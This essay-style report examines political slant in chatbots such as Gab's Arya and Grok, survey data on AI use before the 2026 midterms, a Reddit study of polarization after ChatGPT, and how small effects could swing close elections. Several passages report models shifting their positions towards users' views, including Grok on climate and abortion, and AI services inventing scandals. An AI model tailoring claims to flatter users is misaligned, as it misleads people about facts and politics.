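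Arya, the chatbot of the right-wing social network Gab, is the clearest commercial example of a politically slanted chatbot. Gab's chief executive, Andrew Torba, has called Arya's right-wing stance "a foundational feature", according to the advocacy group Blue Square Alliance. Its lean therefore came from its owner and did not need users' choices to produce it.

Tests give conflicting results on how conservative Arya is. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave seven chatbots two political quizzes in 2025, and Arya was the most conservative on both. When asked to rate the parties from 0 to 100, it gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70, while nearly every other chatbot gave both 50 or declined. The Washington Post's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) also tested Arya, but there the chatbot gave only left-leaning arguments in 50%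 of its answers and only right-leaning ones in 3%, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*.

The methods probably explain part of the conflict. The Brookings researchers made the chatbots pick from a list of options, whereas Schaul had them write up to 30 words of their own. Schaul used the models' developer interfaces and the newspaper's own instructions, so Arya may have answered without any standing instructions Gab gives it on its site. Gab may also have changed the model between the tests.

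A chatbot's partisan label may not match its answers. Truth Search, the chatbot on President Trump's network Truth Social, runs on Perplexity's technology. The Brookings researchers found that all its citations came from a handful of conservative outlets, but its quiz answers still placed it on the left. Many of the citations had little to do with the question, so they seem to have been added to the answers without shaping them.

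The little that is known suggests that Arya, Gab's chatbot, has not found the large audience we would expect if people strongly wanted AI that shared their politics. Blue Square Alliance's *Gab AI* reports that Arya has written tens of thousands of replies to people who tagged it on X. Users on X made almost 1.7 million requests to Grok and Perplexity in about seven months of 2025. The two counts may cover different periods, but the gap is very large.

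Arya is a poor test of demand, though, because it worked badly. When the Brookings researchers asked it each question three times, its answers varied on 42.5% of the questions, and it sometimes scrambled "Strongly agree" into "agreeStrongly". Many conservatives would also avoid anything made by Gab, which is known for its extremist users.

### Grok's intended and measured lean

Grok is a better test of whether the spiral has already begun, because it is a capable general chatbot with a conservative reputation, and the people who consult it on X are more often Republicans than Democrats.

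Grok's owner, Elon Musk, has tried to move it to the right. In July 2025, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised a fix, and the next day's version named low birth rates instead, according to Brookings. That month, xAI's standing instructions told Grok to assume that subjective views from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could support (Fortune, 2025).

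These changes only partly worked. The New York Times put the same political questions to successive versions of Grok. By July 11, Grok's answers had moved right on more than half of the questions and left on about a third, mostly those on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). In the Brookings quizzes later that year, Grok had clearly moved right on one but still counted as an "establishment liberal" on the other. In the Washington Post's test in June 2026, 33% of Grok's answers gave only right-leaning arguments and 40% gave only left-leaning ones.

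Grok seems to differ from other models mainly on certain subjects. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six models' positions on 107 proposals from the Swedish election. Grok's positions had an average correlation of 0.63 with those of the other five, while Claude's and Gemini's averaged 0.82. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for), Grok scored −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, and the others averaged +0.83. But *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) found Grok 4.3 close to a small version of GPT-5.4 on the war in Ukraine and only slightly less concerned about climate change.

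In the September 2026 audit, Grok's answers on climate averaged 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when it had no information about the person. When the person had expressed scepticism, roughly a quarter of its answers were outright sceptical.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* found that between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, Grok stopped agreeing with liberals about abortion but kept agreeing with conservatives. The positions it took with strongly liberal users averaged 9.2 out of 10 in February 2026 and no more than 4.7 in July. This is the change that looks most like a spiral. A company that learned mostly from conservative users might well produce this pattern, but one would also expect it if Musk or xAI had simply wanted a more conservative model, and the audit cannot show which happened. The changes of July 2025 fit the second explanation better, since they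 came within days and at least partly through rewritten instructions, whereas training on users' feedback would usually act more slowly.

Grokipedia, the encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok, suggests that Grok's political slant is more complicated than favouring Republicans. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared its biographies of US politicians with Wikipedia's, using a program that estimates from each sentence whether the writer supports conservatives or liberals. In February 2026, 89% of Republicans' biographies scored as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, compared with 53% of Democrats' biographies. The average score for Democrats was nearly the same on both sites.

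The politicians' own views explain this. Among 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, the more conservative a politician was, the further right their biography appeared to lean, and this relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Compared with Wikipedia, Grokipedia's biographies leaned further left for the most liberal politicians and further right for the most conservative. Grokipedia gave no measurable extra help to Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent heavily. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician as that politician's supporters would. But their program can't distinguish taking a side from describing one, so the relationship may be steeper partly because Grokipedia includes more about politicians' positions.

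So far, the clearest political changes in AI systems have come from owners' decisions, and users' feedback may or may not have contributed. An owner could still start a spiral by giving a model a lean that attracts one party's supporters and then training it on their feedback. But an owner who wants a conservative model can also keep adjusting it by hand, without users' feedback.

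## What this could do to public debate

A chatbot's owners can change the political views it expresses by rewriting its instructions, but this affects public debate only if people ask the chatbot about politics. Estimates of how many Americans used AI for information about elections range from 8% of adults to 40%.

### How many people asked AI about the midterms

The lower figure comes from Pew Research Center. In *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, Van Green (2026) reports that 8% of 5,273 adults surveyed on October 12–18 said they were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. The higher figure, which the Algorithms+Elections Project cites, comes from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center.

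Pew asked only about chatbots, a single set of elections, and what people were doing about three weeks before the vote. Someone who had asked ChatGPT about a presidential candidate in 2024, or who had only read an AI summary above search results, should have answered no. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* shows that broader wording can change the result. In that survey of 1,000 adults in March 2026, about 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% sometimes do.

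Survey results can also depend on how people are recruited. Pew recruits its panel at random from the whole population and interviewed 236 members by telephone, which helps it reach people who are seldom online. Surveys that recruit volunteers online often include too many keen users of technology, but they don't always produce high figures. The polling firm Change Research recruited 1,892 registered voters through digital ads and text messages in May, and *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that only 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots.

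Pew's 8% is therefore the better guide to how many people deliberately consulted a chatbot about the midterms. Many more saw AI answers without looking for them. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of adults see such summaries at least sometimes, up from 65% in 2025. That figure covers searches on any subject, so it is an upper limit on the share who saw one about the election.

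Most people who used chatbots for election information wanted facts. According to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76% of them looked up candidates' positions and 71% checked something they had heard elsewhere. But 40% of them, which is about 3% of all adults or roughly 8 million people, wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. That number could grow quickly, since 37% of adults in the Verasight survey were at least somewhat comfortable using AI to help choose a candidate.

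### Advice that opponents cannot answer

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who asked Claude for help with the city's mayoral primary. The voter wanted to keep Spencer Pratt, a Republican, out of the top two. Claude linked to voter guides and advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a member of the City Council. Bass and Raman advanced to the general election, and Pratt lost.

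If a newspaper had given the same advice, Raman's campaign could have replied that Pratt was not a serious threat. But the campaign could not know what Claude had told this voter, or whether Claude was telling thousands of others the same thing. People who expect chatbots to damage public debate often begin by pointing out that candidates can correct a false or one-sided claim only if they know someone has made it.

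The experiments on conspiracy theories give this worry some support. The AI that corrected false claims so well had read the whole conversation, whereas a rival campaign or a journalist would not have the transcript.

A chatbot can give millions of people similar advice while appearing to have no side. This differs from older forms of private persuasion. Voters talk to their families, but families disagree with one another, so their influence is spread among many views. Campaign volunteers talk to voters on their doorsteps, but they openly represent a candidate.

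### Losing a common set of facts

Another fear is that people will no longer argue from the same facts. Lauren Woodman, president of the data organization USAFacts, warned in September 2026 that Americans might be unable to take part in civic conversation because they were working from "different sets of facts". Woodman was talking about government data rather than AI, and the survey behind the warning shows that the problem does not depend on chatbots. AP-NORC (2026) found that, over two years in which the presidency changed hands, the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% to 49%, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%.

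Chatbots could make this worse by giving people different answers to the same factual question. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes an analysis of 151,872 answers from seven AI services about 63 closely contested races. Accuracy differed substantially between services, and answers to questions in English and Spanish differed significantly. *Voters Are Using AI to Fact Check* reports that the think tank Demos found misinformation in answers to 34% of its questions about three constituencies in Scotland. The AI services invented scandals, gave wrong election dates and said voters needed identification when they did not.

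Most of these errors are ordinary rather than partisan. They can still leave two neighbours with different beliefs about when to vote, but better search tools and official data could correct many of them without anyone settling a political dispute. Differences in emphasis are harder to correct. For example, ChatGPT's memory shifts answers slightly towards the user's party without necessarily making any statement false.

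### Who configures the model

Whoever writes a popular model's instructions, or decides how to train it, can change what it emphasizes for everybody at once. The argument about concentrated influence therefore does not depend on chatbots being wrong or users being divided. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the evidence on generative AI and elections, cites a large survey in which 79% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI being used to manipulate public opinion on a large scale.

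Americans' chatbot use is already concentrated on ChatGPT, so a change to it would reach most chatbot users. In a February survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 49% of adults said they used a chatbot, and almost as many said they used ChatGPT.

Experiments suggest that deliberate configuration matters much more than a model's default lean. In Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment, models measurably moved people's opinions only when told to argue for one side. An owner who wanted to influence an election would have to change the model's ordinary behaviour, which risks discovery. Users quickly noticed Musk's changes to Grok because they could post its answers publicly.

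Nearly half of the people who used a heavily slanted chatbot in Fisher and colleagues' study did not recognize its bias. A more careful owner might escape notice by using a gentler slant, which would be harder to spot but would probably persuade fewer people. Rules requiring neutral models could limit what owners do, but whoever defined neutrality would then have some of the same influence.

### The case that chatbots moderate opinion

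A more hopeful Financial Times analysis found that the major chatbots nudge people towards moderate positions in line with expert opinion. The philosopher Dan Williams likewise argues that chatbots spread expert opinion.

There are good reasons why this might happen. A social media post can succeed by enraging one group, but the maker of a general chatbot wants customers from both parties and has little to gain from being known for false answers. Developers also test their models on questions with correct answers, and in most fields experts decide which answers are correct. Chatbots also make expert knowledge easier to use. Few people with a doubt about vaccines or tariffs will read the research, but many will ask a chatbot and reply with their own objections.

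In experiments, AI fact-checks and conversations have made people's beliefs more accurate, and the standard chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's study brought people's choices closer together.

But expert opinion and moderate opinion are not the same. On climate change, the scientific consensus is close to one end of the public debate. Economists reject some popular beliefs about immigration and taxes, so a chatbot that spread their views could move a person away from the political centre. On questions that also depend on values, such as the minimum wage, experts can settle only part of the dispute. A chatbot that recommended a compromise on such a question would be moderate, but it would not reflect expert opinion any better.

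The moderating effect also depends on chatbots not shifting towards their users' views. GPT-5.5 kept to the evidence on climate but moved its position on abortion towards the user's, so it may reduce disagreement on settled questions but not on the ones that divide people most. The effect also depends on users trusting chatbots, and a reputation for bias can weaken that trust. If users' choices led models to diverge politically, sceptics of expert opinion could also switch to a model closer to their own views.

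### When everyone asks the same few models

If the hopeful view is right and most people come to share the opinions of a few companies' models, public debate might be calmer and better informed on average, but the public might be less able to notice its own mistakes.

A simple calculation shows why. Imagine five people who each ask a different source whether a claim is true, and suppose each source is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that most of the five get the wrong answer is

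10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%

If all five ask the same model and get the same answer, that chance is 20%. Each person is as well informed as before, but they can no longer correct one another by comparing answers. A single model would have to be wrong less than 5.8% of the time to do better than the five independent sources.

Using models from different companies helps only if they make different mistakes. Developers train on much of the same text and use similar methods, so their models' errors are unlikely to be independent, and asking a second chatbot is a weaker check than it seems. On proposals from the Swedish election, for example, Claude's and Gemini's positions were strongly correlated with those of the other models tested. A high correlation is not a fault in itself, because we would want the models to agree if they were right.

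Expert consensus sometimes changes, too, usually because a minority kept arguing against it. A chatbot that gives only the consensus would be right more often than most of its users, but it would make it harder for the few correct dissenters to find an audience. Explaining the best objections alongside the consensus would preserve some of that argument.

This objection and the fear of separate facts call for opposite remedies. Making every model give the same answers would protect a common set of facts, but it would also make a shared error more harmful and give more influence to whoever chose the answers.

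### Political discussion on Reddit after ChatGPT's release

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments in which people talk to a chatbot alone. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) examines what people write to one another, using millions of comments posted on Reddit's largest political forum before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

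The researchers measured each comment's slant by comparing its words and phrases with those that liberal and conservative members of Congress used in speeches in 2021. After the release, people who had leaned liberal or conservative wrote comments that leaned further in the same direction. The average change was enough to move a typical commenter on either side into the most extreme 30% of that side. People near the centre moved slightly left.

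Hostility fell at the same time. The average drop in toxicity was enough to make a typical comment less toxic than about 80% of comments. This combination is surprising because political scientists usually expect extreme opinions and incivility to rise together.

Wang and colleagues could not see who had used ChatGPT, so they estimated it from signs such as comment length, use of passive verbs and how predictable the wording was to a language model. Comments that seemed AI-assisted were more likely to echo the post they answered. This strengthened the shared view when the commenter and the original poster were on the same side. It also softened disagreement between people on opposite sides, but that effect was much weaker.

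This sycophancy differs from the kind in most experiments because the comments shifted towards the post being answered, not towards the writer's usual position. Whether it polarizes a forum would therefore depend partly on how often people reply to posts from their own side.

Polarization rose mostly among people who commented less often, whose writing also showed the strongest signs of AI use. Frequent commenters became more civil but hardly more polarized. Even comments that appeared to be written entirely by humans became more civil, and the researchers suggest that AI-assisted comments changed the forum's norms.

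The timing of ChatGPT's release is a weakness in the study. ChatGPT came out three weeks after the 2022 midterm elections and became available to everyone at once, so the researchers could not randomly assign who got it. Their additional tests suggest that neither the elections nor a general rise in polarization across Reddit explains the result, but cannot rule out every other change on the forum as an explanation.

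The size of the effect is also hard to explain by direct use of ChatGPT. If slant on each side follows a bell curve, moving a typical author into the most extreme 30% is a shift of about 0.5 SD. If one author in ten used ChatGPT and the rest were unaffected, those users would have had to shift by about 5 SD to produce that average, which is implausible. Either far more authors used ChatGPT, or it also influenced authors who did not use it, or something else contributed.

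The measure itself could partly explain the result. ChatGPT writes more formally than most Reddit users, and a comment that says "reproductive rights" instead of "abortion stuff" may resemble a Democrat's speech more closely without expressing a more liberal view. AI-assisted comments were also longer, which gives them more room for such phrases. Even a real change in what people write does not prove that they changed their minds, since someone may post a ChatGPT draft that is stronger than their own opinion.

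The study is therefore better evidence that AI can change a forum's tone and content than that it makes people's opinions more extreme. It doesn't contradict the convergence Conlon and Schwardmann found. Their participants used a chatbot to help them decide something, while Reddit users may have used one to write for an audience.

### Small effects in a close election

An average effect that looks trivial in an experiment can exceed the margin of an election. In 2020, Joe Biden won Georgia by 11,779 votes out of about 5 million. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost 6 million.

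Suppose that in a state with 5 million voters, 1% of those who use AI for election information switch between the two main candidates because of it. Each switch changes the margin by two votes. The table shows the change in the margin if all these voters switch in the same direction, and if 55% switch one way and 45% the other.

| Voters who use AI for election information | All switch the same way | 55% one way, 45% the other |
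|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8,000 votes | 800 votes |
| 40% | 40,000 votes | 4,000 votes |

The 1% is invented, so these figures show only what the result depends on. If all the voters who switched had moved in the same direction, the effect would have been too small to reverse Georgia's result with 8% of voters using AI but more than large enough with 40%, so the gap between the two survey estimates matters a great deal. Direction matters even more, because a 55–45 split among those who switched cancels nine-tenths of the effect.

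AI's effects on an election result would probably cancel out at least partly, because ChatGPT's memory tilts its answers towards each user's own party and rival campaigns can both use AI to persuade. If one company gave a widely used model a political lean, the effects would not cancel out in this way, because the model would push most users in the same direction. Such a lean is therefore a greater danger to an election result than personalization, even if personalization does more to divide opinion.

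Effects can also fade before people vote, unless the conversation happens the night before the election. In Lin and colleagues' experiments with voters, about a third of the effect remained after a month, which would reduce a change of 8,000 votes to about 2,700.

Voters in those experiments also faced a chatbot that was trying to persuade them, whereas most people who ask a chatbot about an election want facts. The answers they get could still affect whether they vote, which most of the persuasion experiments did not measure.

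An effect large enough to decide an election might be impossible to find in the results. In the example with 8% of voters using AI, 4,000 people switch, which is 0.08% of the electorate. Researchers who compared the votes of people with and without access to AI would need about 6 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that shift, which is more than the state's whole electorate. If they studied only people who use AI for election information, the shift would be one percentage point and they would need only about 40,000 people in each group. The largest persuasion experiments have been about that size, but they measured opinions just after a conversation rather than votes.
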